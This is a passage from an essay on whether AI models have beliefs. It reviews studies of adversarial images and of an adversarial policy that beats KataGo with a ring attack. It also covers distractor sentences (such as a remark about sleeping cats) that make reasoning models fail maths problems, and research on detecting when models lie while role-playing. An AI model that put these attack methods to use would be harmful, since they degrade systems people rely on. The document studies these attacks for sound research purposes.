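Elsayed and colleagues say their pictures do not fool people who can look as long as they want. They offer two explanations. People may be more robust than networks, because later stages of processing in the brain correct the first impression. Or people may be just as vulnerable, but to different pictures, which nobody can find using networks that lack those later stages.

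Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people saw two almost identical versions of a photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a named category, such as a cat. For example, both versions might show an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". When pixel values could change by at most 2 levels out of 255, people chose the version altered towards the named category 52% of the time, against 50% by guessing. A network not used to make the pictures did so 85.3% of the time.

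An effect of two points is tiny, but with so many participants it is very unlikely to be luck, and it grew with the size of the alteration. People rarely misnamed these pictures when asked directly what they showed, just as someone can say which of two clouds looks more like a camel while knowing that neither is one. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks both respond to subtle statistical patterns in pictures. If so, the classifier that answers "cat" is giving far too much weight to a faint cue that people can also detect, and its mistake is less arbitrary than it looks.

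### Pictures that most people get wrong

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) produced much larger effects in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* by using better networks to find the alterations. They trained these networks on adversarial pictures, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done, which made the networks harder to fool. Then they altered photographs of animals over hundreds of small steps, following the network's gradient at each step and keeping the total change within a fixed limit.

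Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose from nine kinds of animal. At the limit on alteration size that the researchers mostly used, about 90% of the answers no longer named the original animal. When they aimed an alteration at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Alterations of the same size made with an ordinary network had almost no effect. Alterations had to be roughly twice as large to make people err as often as a comparable network did.

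These people may not have been making mistakes. Spread evenly over the picture, the permitted change would move every value by about 20 levels out of 255, ten times the smallest limit in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments, and the network can concentrate the change where it has the most effect. Gaziv and colleagues counted any answer that differed from the original label as an error, but a photograph of a frog retouched until most people see a dog may now be a picture of a dog. Elsayed and colleagues recognised this problem and relied on people with unlimited time to settle what a picture shows. Gaziv and colleagues tried viewing times of up to 800 milliseconds, which is not long enough to settle it. Answering "dog" would be a mistake if people recognised the frog after studying the picture for a minute, but if they still saw a dog, the picture would have become a picture of a dog.

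A woman who believes that the picture shows a dog will press "dog", so in either case the answer is not a leak, just as the Müller-Lyer illusion is not.

### Can people guess the machine's label?

Some adversarial pictures look like nothing in particular. One looks to a person like grey bars over a swirling background, but a classifier labels it "crossword puzzle". Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could predict such labels. They showed about 200 people 48 of these pictures, each with the classifier's label and another label picked at random, and asked which one the classifier had given. People chose correctly 74% of the time.

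In further experiments, people did better than chance with coloured static, altered photographs and a computer model of an orange that a classifier misclassifies as a power drill. When all 48 labels were on the screen, 88% of the participants chose the machine's label more often than guessing would predict. Results were similar when the experimenters didn't mention a machine and asked, "What is this?"

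That 88% overstates how much people and machine agreed. As Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, it includes everyone who matched the machine on as few as 2 of the 48 pictures. By the same method, 45% of blindfolded people would count as agreeing with the machine. On average, participants matched it on about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% by guessing, and none of 335 people matched it on half of them.

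Dujmović and colleagues then made the alternatives more plausible. For a picture of a glowing orange curve that a classifier labels "volcano", they offered people "volcano" alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can contain such a curve. With alternatives like these, people chose the classifier's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they chose it 49.8% of the time. The classifier had chosen from a thousand labels with more than 99% confidence. So people can often see how a label relates to a picture, but they rarely see why the classifier would choose it over every other label.

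Zhou and Firestone have a good reply to the charge that the labels are absurd. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one, but a classifier can't make this distinction because it has to give its best label, even when none fits. We can test this explanation on a vision-language model, which can express the distinction. We could show it the grey bars and ask, as Watanabe did with illusions, what the picture is and what it looks like. If it describes an abstract pattern that looks a little like a crossword, then the classifier's strange answer came mostly from its limited choice of labels. If it treats the picture as an actual crossword, then the limited choice of labels doesn't fully explain the error.

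### Firestone's conditions for a fair comparison

Developmental psychologists have long had to compare minds that can't take the same tests. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one that rests on a table. They may drop toys only because they can't control their hands. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that machines deserve the same care. Millière and Rathkopf draw on this article in their own account of competence and performance. Firestone proposes three ways to make a comparison fair:

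1. **Give the machine human limits.** Some alterations are too small for an ordinary screen to display, so people never get the chance to respond to them. Elsayed and colleagues met this condition by making their networks view each picture through something like a human eye.
2. **Give people the machine's limits.** Zhou and Firestone did this when they made people choose from the machine's labels.
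3. **Fit the task to each of them.** People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph but suddenly fail if the patch shrinks a little more. Networks seemed to get worse only gradually. But the experimenters had picked patches that were informative to people. When other researchers picked patches that were informative to a network, its accuracy dropped just as suddenly.

A fair test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among people never learn to speak, but this may be only because they lack the right vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, who learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone's machine example is judging whether two shapes are the same. People found this easy, but several networks of the type then commonly used for vision did little better than chance. The people and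 the networks chose between the same two answers, and poor visual acuity did not explain the networks' failure.

Firestone treats all this as separate from whether a machine has a mind. But we can also use the conditions when assessing a model's supposed beliefs, to identify which failures to discount before interpreting the rest.

### A champion that loses to a trick

Go comes close to meeting these conditions without any arrangements, because people and machines play on the same board with the same moves. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. KataGo was the strongest freely available Go program in 2022. Its network suggests moves and estimates its chance of winning, and the program searches thousands of positions before it plays. With that much search, it is much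 stronger than the best human players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check what the copy would do in any position, but had no access to the network's weights. Its training took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The first attack caused KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers added a rule to stop this and trained the attacker again. It then learned to make KataGo leave a large ring of stones open to capture. KataGo's developer later added positions from such attacks to the program's training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new versions of the ring attack still worked.

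| KataGo network | Positions examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, with the rule about passing | None | 100% |
| 2022, with the rule about passing | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022, without the rule | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, retrained against attacks | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |

Amateurs beat the attacker, although it beats a program that beats professionals. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out by themselves and win consistently.

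KataGo lost most of its games even when it examined ten million positions before each move, so the main problem here can't be haste, which Cappelen and Dever blamed for ChatGPT's failure on the farmer's riddle.

KataGo's blind spot is a real version of the bishop bug in Dennett's chess program. Someone who assumes that KataGo wants to win and can tell when a group is in danger will expect it to save the ring. It doesn't, which is a clear leak, but the repair only requires adding that KataGo misjudges large groups that form a ring. A player who knows this can predict the blunder and exploit it. In nearly every other position, a human opponent's best prediction is still that KataGo will find a strong move.

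The blind spot also supports the sceptic. Beginners learn in their first lesson that a group dies when it has no empty points beside it, whatever its shape. If KataGo applied that rule to every group, a ring would be no harder for it than a straight line. Its failure suggests that some of its successes come from a narrower skill, which is the third step of the robustness strategy. Retraining made KataGo harder to beat, but it had evidently not learned a general lesson from the earlier attacks, because new ones worked by using different shapes inside the ring, all of them easy for a person to handle. The published win rates stop at the network of May 2024, so we can't tell from them whether a KataGo of 2026 is still vulnerable.

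### Cats and coin tosses

An attacker may need only an irrelevant sentence to make a language model err. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would make reasoning models get maths problems wrong. Their main target was DeepSeek R1, a leading open model of early 2025. Because R1 was slow and expensive to run, they searched on a cheaper relative, DeepSeek V3.

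They began with 1,618 problems that V3 could solve. Another model, GPT-4o, kept adding words to each problem until V3 failed or 20 attempts had gone by. This worked for 574 problems, and 114 of the altered versions also made R1 fail. When the researchers checked R1's failures by hand, only 60% of the altered problems still meant the same as the originals. From these they picked out three additions that fit any problem:

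- advice always to save at least 20% of one's earnings;
- "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives";
- a question asking whether the answer could be around 175.

One example problem is to find the chance of getting at least ten heads in 12 tosses of a fair coin, given that the first two are heads. The correct answer is 7/128. With the remark about cats at the end of the problem, V3 answered 7/32, four times the correct value.

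On 225 new problems, the three additions together raised R1's error rate from 1.5% to 4.5%, or from about three problems to about ten. This looks like a threefold increase, but the higher figure counts a problem if *any* of the three additions led to a wrong answer. An attacker with three tries will do better than one with a single try even if the additions have no effect. If R1 went wrong on 1.5% of single tries, and the errors were independent, three tries would catch it out on

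1 − 0.985³ = 4.4%

of problems. R1's errors probably weren't independent, since some problems are harder than others, but the results for single additions are still a better guide. They multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. If these figures follow the order in which Rajeev and colleagues list the additions, the cats had no effect on R1 at all, although the paper's summary credits them with more than doubling the chance of a wrong answer.

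The two additions that seem to have worked are also the two that make some sense as part of a problem. The advice about saving was added to a question about Kim, who spends $25,000 on a shop, pays $1,500 a month in expenses and recovers the cost in ten months. Her monthly revenue is $4,000, but V3 answered $4,625. She would need that much if she had to set aside a fifth of her profit before paying back the cost (2,500 ÷ 0.8 + 1,500 = 4,625). V3 seems to have taken the advice as a condition of the problem, as a careful student might. The other addition asks whether the answer could be around 175, and many pupils would take that as a hint if a teacher asked it.

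The evidence is weakest for the remark about sleeping cats, although it would be a much clearer leak, because no belief about cats could explain a wrong answer about coins. The additions also made the models' answers longer. For OpenAI's o1, 26.4% of answers grew to more than one and a half times their original length. This may resemble the delay in the Stroop task, although answers to the same problem vary in length anyway.

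All these models are old as of December 2026, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. Rajeev and colleagues also published their sentences, and developers may have trained newer models on them, as they seem to have done with "strawberry". A researcher would have to search for new sentences to find out whether a current model has the weakness.

### Unequal access

Perhaps people look robust only because nobody can attack them with the methods used on networks. By computing one gradient, an attacker can learn how to change all 150,528 values of a picture to mislead a network. Nobody can compute a gradient through a brain. To get the same information from a person, an attacker would have to change one value at a time and ask her each time what she saw. At one question a second, a single step of the attack would take almost 42 hours, and Gaziv and colleagues took at least 200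 steps for each picture. An attacker can also copy a network, run many attempts at once and reset it after each one, whereas a person remembers the last picture, gets bored and eventually stops.

If nobody could have found such inputs for people even if they existed, the fact that nobody has found them is very weak evidence that they don't exist. The experiments give this point some support, since pictures made with ordinary networks hardly affected people, but pictures made with more humanlike networks affected them a lot. Gaziv and colleagues think their results underestimate how easily people's answers can change, because their networks are still imperfect models of human vision.

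However, unequal access can excuse only errors that an attacker needs special access to find. Rabe and colleagues got leading models to miscount letters within a few attempts, and changing a few words in ordinary riddles was enough to make most of the models answer them wrongly. People have long had the same sort of access to each other when asking riddles.

KataGo is a harder case. Wang and colleagues needed a copy of it to find the ring attack, and nobody can make a frozen copy of a human champion. But people have played Go for many centuries, often for money or honour, so they had good reason to look for a trick like this. They found many traps, but as far as anyone knows, none lets a player who loses to amateurs beat champions nine times out of ten.

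A Go champion who lost to a trick like the one that beat KataGo would study the game and be ready the next time. KataGo's network stayed the same from one game to the next, and the attacker's training depended on that. The argument from unequal access therefore conflates two differences between people and networks like KataGo's. We can't copy or reset a person, which limits what an attacker can discover. People also learn from being fooled, which would keep even an attacker with perfect access from using the same trick for long.

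Firestone's first condition suggests a fairer test, in which the attacker faces the same limits as someone trying to fool a person. She would have no copy of the model, no gradients, and only about a hundred attempts. The model would keep a record of every earlier attempt, including the successful ones. If she could still make it fail whenever she liked, unequal access would poorly explain the failures.

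### Magicians, fraudsters and cows

People have long attacked other people without using gradients. A magician pretends to pass a coin from his right hand to his left and looks at his left hand, and most of the audience believes the coin is there. The trick works on many people at once, even though they all expect to be fooled. A fraudster phones a grandmother, says her grandson is in jail and asks for bail money by tonight. He knows nothing about her brain, but he can try the story on a thousand grandmothers and keep the lines that work. Rajeev and colleagues found their sentences in much the same way.

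So people, like machines, have weaknesses that others can exploit at will. But these victims act as we would predict from their beliefs. The audience thinks that the coin is in the magician's left hand and gasps when he opens it. The grandmother thinks that her grandson is in jail and sends the money because she loves him. The fraudster relies on describing her in terms of beliefs and desires, and his plan would fail if they didn't guide what she does. Magic and fraud show how easily people acquire false beliefs, which is not the same as a leak. They are a fair precedent for V3's mistake about Kim's savings, but not for KataGo's lost ring.

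A closer parallel is a trick that children use to cause an error on purpose. They ask a friend to say "silk" ten times and then ask what cows drink. Many people answer "milk", although they know that cows drink water. Repeating "silk" is as irrelevant to the question as sleeping cats are to coins, and the trick works on people its inventor never met. The answer is a leak because no belief about cows explains it, and we have to mention how recently spoken sounds and familiar associations bring a word to mind.

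The friend will probably groan, say "water" and refuse to fall for it again. Rajeev and colleagues did not report whether their models would correct themselves in this way, and they assumed, without testing anyone, that people ignore the added sentences. Researchers could easily test both by giving volunteers and a current model the same problems, with and without a newly found irrelevant sentence, and then asking them to check their wrong answers. If the sentence misled both and both then corrected most of their mistakes, the silk trick would be a good precedent for the model's errors. If the model defended its answer about the coins, as ChatGPT defended its miscounted e's, the comparison would fail, because the friend would probably admit the mistake.

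## How often models fail, and whether their beliefs are stable

An attacker who finds a question that a model gets wrong has shown that the model has a weakness, but not how often it affects other users. That frequency matters to any defence of models that compares their errors to human ones. A man who pours juice into his coffee once a year plainly knows which carton is which, but if he did it every other morning, we would wonder whether he knew. Consistency matters too, because a model that is usually right could still give answers that no single set of beliefs would predict.

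### 544 easy questions

The most recent large test of models' simple mistakes is *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026). They started from widely shared social media posts about models' elementary errors, used them to list basic skills, such as counting objects or reading text in a picture, and then wrote new questions for each skill. One question includes a picture of a group of coffee mugs, and the model has to count the mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them.

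Each question had to be easy to explain, easy for people to answer, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models had to fail it at least once in four tries. The researchers then wrote variations on each question, for instance by changing the names or the layout of a picture, and kept only those that also made at least one model fail. After further checks, they had 544 questions in 136 families of four, and 58% of the questions included a picture.

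They asked 18 models every question six times, without search or other tools. They used the results to calculate how often a model would be right on one try, on all four of four tries, or on at least one of four. The table gives percentages for five models. The last column is the chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for sixteen correct answers in total.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all four tries | Right on some of the four | Wrong on all four | All sixteen right |
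|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 73.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 13.1 | 10.6 | 41.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 31.0 | 16.4 | 18.6 |

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but averaged only 85.8% on the sixteen-answer test. Some drop is inevitable, because small error rates add up. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers had a separate 2.2% chance of being wrong, it would get sixteen right in a row only 70% of the time:

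0.978¹⁶ = 0.70

It actually managed 92.4%, because its errors kept falling on the same few questions.

We expect a person who slips to get it right on another try. Many of Flash-Lite's errors are like that, but hardly any of Astra's are. When the researchers told Astra to think less, the share of questions it answered correctly on some tries but not others rose from 0.4% to 7.2%, while the share it never got right stayed at 2.1%. So extra thinking seems to have removed most of the slips but left a small set of blind spots, which we can't excuse by comparing them to human slips.

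### What the models got wrong

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or miscounted objects. Of 303 counting failures, 173 were off by one or wrong in a single detail. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's thinking lowered its sixteen-answer score on mathematical and rule-following questions from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its vision score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Too little thinking is therefore a much better explanation for some text errors than for visual errors.

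Misperceiving a picture, like the Müller-Lyer illusion, is not a leak. A model that mistakes four mugs for five and answers "five" is giving the answer we would expect from its false belief.

Other errors are harder to reconcile with calling the models believers. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the famous version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise, even though the researchers had set it to think at length. In 42 cases, a model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. These are clear leaks, because nothing in the model's working would lead us to expect that answer. Nearly all of them presumably came from the smallest models, which made most errors of this kind. The percentages are approximate because an AI model assigned the causes, though a second one agreed with it in 84% of cases.

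When one of the twelve best models failed in a family, it usually failed only one of the four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions produced 11 failures combined. The models came from three companies, so it seems more likely that something about that question makes it difficult for systems of this kind. On the robustness strategy, the failures would instead count as evidence that the models never had the skill. Kelly and colleagues had people try only the first question in each family, so we don't know whether people also find the question the models failed harder.

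### Why this is not an everyday error rate

The researchers chose questions that models had failed and left out easy questions that models always got right, so the 7% error rate in the table for Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't measure how often it gets easy questions wrong in general. Diaries of action slips have the same defect, because they record slips and leave out the actions people performed correctly.

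A little arithmetic shows why we can't correct for this afterwards. Each candidate question gave five models four tries, so there were twenty chances for one of them to fail. Suppose that every model had a 1% chance of failing on any try, whatever the question. The proportion of questions that would catch at least one model would be

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

and those questions would be no harder than the rest. At the other extreme, a question would also qualify if one model got it wrong every time. The finished set may contain both sorts. To get an everyday rate, we would need to know how often each kind of question comes up in ordinary use, and how often models fail on a fair sample of that kind.

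The bias probably makes the models look worse at easy questions than they are. Although all but two of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished writing the questions, newer models often share their predecessors' weaknesses. Everyday error rates could still be higher than these figures, because people also ask models to do long jobs in which one mistake can spoil the result.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) instead revised existing tests to find the hardest one on which a model scores 100%. Six of the tests are in mathematics and range from single operations to high school problems. This method avoids picking questions because models fail them, but a school test is still not a sample of what people ask. For that, researchers would have to draw real requests at random and check the answers, including those to routine requests.

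### How well people do

Four people tried the first question in each of 315 families, using only pen and paper, and were right 80.3% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then dropped every family where fewer than three of the four people solved the first question. On the 136 families that passed this and the other checks, people were right 90.8% of the time. The three-of-four rule guarantees a score of at least 75%, so it accounts for some of the improvement.

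Twelve of the 18 models scored above 90.8% on a single try. This is only a rough comparison, since the models also answered the variations, but it gives no reason to think that any competent person would get everything right. Three of the four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. Three of the four also left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence, a mistake much like miscounting the r's in "strawberry".

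The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of measuring other minds against an exaggerated view of human performance. An example is comparing a model's worst answer with what a careful person would say on a good day. The remedy is to give people the same test and count their mistakes as strictly as the model's.

People and models differ in where they go wrong, though. On the original 315 questions, people did worst at mathematics and rule-following (76%) and best at vision (84%). On the final set, models did best at mathematics (98%) and worst at vision (83%). So even where the overall error rates are similar, the errors may have different causes.

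No one has given people the sixteen-answer test, so we don't know what a fair human score would be. If a person had a separate 90.8% chance of getting each question right, she would get all sixteen right only about 21% of the time, far less often than the best models did. But in practice her errors would probably cluster, as Astra's did, and she would remember her earlier answers, whereas the models started afresh each time.

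### Changing one's mind about a gamble

Economists have better evidence on how consistent people are, because they have spent decades asking people the same questions twice. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Orme and Hey (1994) gave people the same 100 choices between pairs of gambles on two occasions. People in such experiments often choose differently the second time.

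Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, measured how often people reverse their choices between the same gambles. In their first experiment, 155 people chose between the same 47 pairs of gambles four times in one session, and any two choices a person made about the same pair agreed 80.7% of the time. In the second, 28 people made 72 choices twelve times over three days, and agreement was 76.0%. They cite earlier experiments with rates of 79% and 89.8%. Across these experiments, people reversed between a tenth and a quarter of their choices, although the gambles had not changed.

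These reversals need not mean that people have no preferences. Suppose a woman prefers one gamble but picks it only 89% of the time. The chance that she makes the same choice twice is

0.89² + 0.11² = 0.80

which is about what Spicer and colleagues found. People may also reverse themselves because they hardly care which gamble they get. In the first experiment, choices were more consistent when the gambles differed more in average payoff. And when one gamble was clearly better, 155 of the 166 people who took part chose it at least ten times out of twelve.

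Practice made people more consistent, but not more rational in the usual sense. Their choices moved away from the gamble with the higher average payoff and towards the one less likely to produce the worst outcome. Hey's *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?* reports that practice reduces the noise in some people's choices, while for others it remains high.

People's answers also depend on how they are asked. Many are more willing to gamble when told that the safe option means losing part of their money than when told that it means keeping the rest. People may also choose a near-certain chance of winning $4 over a one-in-three chance of winning $16, yet put a higher price on the second gamble. If beliefs and preferences had to produce the same answer however we asked, people would not have them.

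### One number behind sixteen answers

Economists often explain such data by assuming that a person has a fairly stable preference and that noise disturbs each choice. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a model's beliefs in much the same way. They ask whether a single hidden number between 0 and 1 can account for what a model says and decides about one uncertain fact. If it can, we may call that number the model's degree of belief.

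The study used 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the model saw details such as a patient's age, weight and medical history, and the unknown fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and had to judge one player. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would give the higher average result.

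For each case, the model answered sixteen prompts, each in a separate exchange. In three, it estimated how likely the fact was, as a number, as one of five ranges, or in words from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In one, it made a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. In the other twelve, it made a decision involving a probability threshold, a bet or a pair of costs, with four versions of each type.

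These twelve prompts match in threes. Consider the following instructions about one patient:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Accept a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy person.

Let p be the probability of disease. On average, the bet gains 4p points and loses 1 − p, so it is worth taking when 4p > 1 − p, or p > 20%. The screening decision has the same threshold, because the average loss is 4p from not screening and 1 − p from screening. Someone who cares only about the average result should say yes to all three if she thinks the patient has a 30% chance of disease, and no to all three if she thinks the chance is 10%. The other versions replace 4 with 2, 9 or 19, which moves the threshold to 33.3%, 10% or 5%.

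Smolin and Wilder assume that a model is more likely to say yes as its hidden belief z rises. In a slightly rearranged form, their rule is:

log-odds of "yes" = b × (log-odds of z − log-odds of t)

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The number t is the belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and b measures how sharply its answers change around that point. If t is 20% and b is 3, a model with a belief of 30% says yes 83% of the time, and one with a belief of 10% says yes 8% of the time.

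The researchers fitted the rule on one set of cases and tested it on new ones, because it would prove little if they adjusted it to answers they had already seen. In each new case, they worked out z from only some of the model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For example, they used a model's three statements about how likely a patient was to have the disease to predict its thirteen decisions about that patient, and they also used the decisions to predict the statements.

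### Strong and weak models

This worked well for the most capable of the nine models. The predictions for these models put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, the answer to a single question asking for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

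Weaker models were much less predictable. They tended to say yes more often as their inferred belief rose, but the relationship was weak. Many also showed framing effects, needing to be more confident of a disease when the decision was framed as a bet than when it was framed as an equivalent threshold. These effects were largely absent in the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra.

If we assume that the model wants only to maximise its points, a framing effect of this kind is a leak. But it is systematic, so we can add that the model is reluctant to bet and go on predicting its behaviour from its beliefs, as we would with a cautious friend. Smolin and Wilder point out that the reluctance might even be reasonable if the model dislikes risk. They suggest that a weak model may have a degree of belief that guides its decisions but that it can't reliably turn into a percentage.

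When the researchers fitted the rule without any bets, or without one of the three areas, it still accurately predicted strong models' decisions in the cases left out. Its predictions for weak models got significantly worse. On this evidence, the intentional description works better as models improve, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it were only a flattering way to talk about word prediction.

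No person took the same test, so we can't say whether 60% to 90% is high or low by human standards. Doctors would be an obvious comparison. A doctor who judged 500 patients in sixteen ways, without seeing her earlier answers, would surely contradict herself sometimes.

### What a simple formula could do

The hidden number may not be a belief. A spreadsheet could work out a patient's risk from age, weight and medical history and compare it with whatever threshold the user enters. One number would predict all its answers, but hardly anybody would say that the spreadsheet believes the patient is ill. A model's sixteen answers might likewise agree because it reads the same profile and works out the risk again each time.

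The three areas partly answer this, since a kidney formula can't be used to judge a game of Werewolf. But the experiment covers only single decisions about yes-or-no questions. Nobody argued with the model, gave it new evidence or left it to act on its belief over several days. The model had nothing at stake in its bets, and accepting one only meant writing another sentence. A person's belief lasts, combines with other beliefs and affects what they say and do even when nobody has asked about it.

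Smolin and Wilder themselves found that a model's belief depends partly on what it has just written. They had two models reason about each of 30 cases five times without naming a probability, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers about a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A belief may therefore belong partly to the conversation and partly to the network. People also change their estimates as they think, but a person doesn't have five separate trains of thought about one patient, each without access to the others.

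### Beliefs that change with the prompt

Other researchers think this dependence on context is a serious obstacle. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that a model's beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals do. They wanted to know when a model is lying, and one can't call a false statement a lie without knowing what the speaker believes.

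In one example, researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, and then found it very hard to make Gemini give up the claim. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the effect disappeared. They infer that the first instruction changed what Gemini believed about itself. In other tests, they had models act out scenes that called for lying, such as a guard hiding a security breach from the President. When told to stop role-playing, the models almost always went back to their normal identity, which suggests that they had never believed the scene.

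Few people would accept that they were someone else because a letter told them so, since they have a body, a family and decades of memories as evidence. A model has only its training and the text in front of it, so believing an instruction about its own name may not be foolish. Smith and colleagues don't provide a measure of how stable human beliefs are. The gambling experiments don't either, because people can waver between two similar bets without wavering about their own names. The claim is convincing for beliefs about identity, where human stability is clear, but it still needs testing for ordinary matters of fact.

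It also doesn't contradict the results on kidney disease and Werewolf, because those experiments kept the evidence the same and changed only the question, whereas Gemini received new information. One could combine the two designs by putting an irrelevant story or a different persona before each patient's profile and then asking the sixteen questions. If the answers all shifted together, the model would still have a coherent belief, but anyone could change it without giving the model a good reason. If they shifted in different directions, the model would have no single belief.

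### Belief by degrees

Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, suggests that we might ask how far, and in what ways, models' states resemble our beliefs, instead of whether models have beliefs. States can differ in how readily they respond to evidence, how freely they combine with other states, and how much emotional force they have. Much of what a model learns from a user lasts only as long as the conversation, and the model presumably feels no anguish when it gives up an opinion. But human beliefs vary too. A person's religion may shape her whole life, while her belief about where she left her glasses lasts only until she finds them.

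Schwitzgebel treats delusions similarly. He would rather describe what the patient says and does than insist on a yes or no answer about whether the patient believes the delusion. With language models, we can at least use different evidence to answer different parts of the question. GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions about patients fit its stated probabilities closely, so in that respect its states are very like beliefs. Gemini's view of its own name is less like a belief, because a single line of text can replace it.

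A graded description could become an excuse for never reaching a conclusion. A hospital can use a model to advise on screening without settling whether the model has a mind, but the hospital needs to know whether the model's advice will match the probability it reports. A graded description is useful only if it gives a definite answer to questions like that.

Shevlin also considers the worry that this approach would imply that Dennett's chess computer has beliefs. He replies that the computer's belief-like states concern only chess, whereas a language model's cover almost everything people write about and can combine to produce new ideas. The same reply applies to the spreadsheet.

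### Prediction as proof and as symptom

If further tests show that we can predict nearly everything a model does by attributing beliefs and aims to it, an interpretationist would say that it has those beliefs, because on that view nothing more is needed. Dennett thought beliefs were more than a convenience for the observer. In his view, the predictions work because they pick out real patterns in behaviour, which someone who described only the circuits would miss. It is less clear how accurate the predictions must be, since "well enough" is not a specific threshold. A model's blind spots make the predictions less accurate, but without a threshold we can't say how many blind spots would rule out belief.

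Jerry Fodor, who used the Müller-Lyer illusion to separate seeing from believing, thought belief required more than predictable behaviour. On his view, to believe something is to have an inner representation of it, with parts that the system can recombine, and the representation has to cause the behaviour. Successful prediction is then only a symptom of belief, which can have other causes. Smith and colleagues mention a machine that looks up every reply in an enormous table. We might predict its replies very well by ascribing beliefs to it, but it would have no inner representations that could be those beliefs.

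Some philosophers require believers to have still more human features. Shevlin cites an account on which evidence against a belief makes the believer uncomfortable, and a belief left alone grows stronger over time. Language models probably don't meet these conditions, however consistent they are. But the account describes human psychology, and it would also rule out an alien that reasoned well and didn't mind being wrong.

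Successful predictions should still make Fodor a little more confident that the model has the belief, since an inner state that drives all sixteen answers would be one good explanation of why they agree. To check for such a state, researchers would have to look for something inside the network that tracks the patient's risk, increase it artificially and see whether the stated probability, the bets and the screening decisions all moved together. If they searched thoroughly and found nothing, Fodor would have reason to deny that the model had the belief, while Dennett could go on attributing it as long as the predictions came true.
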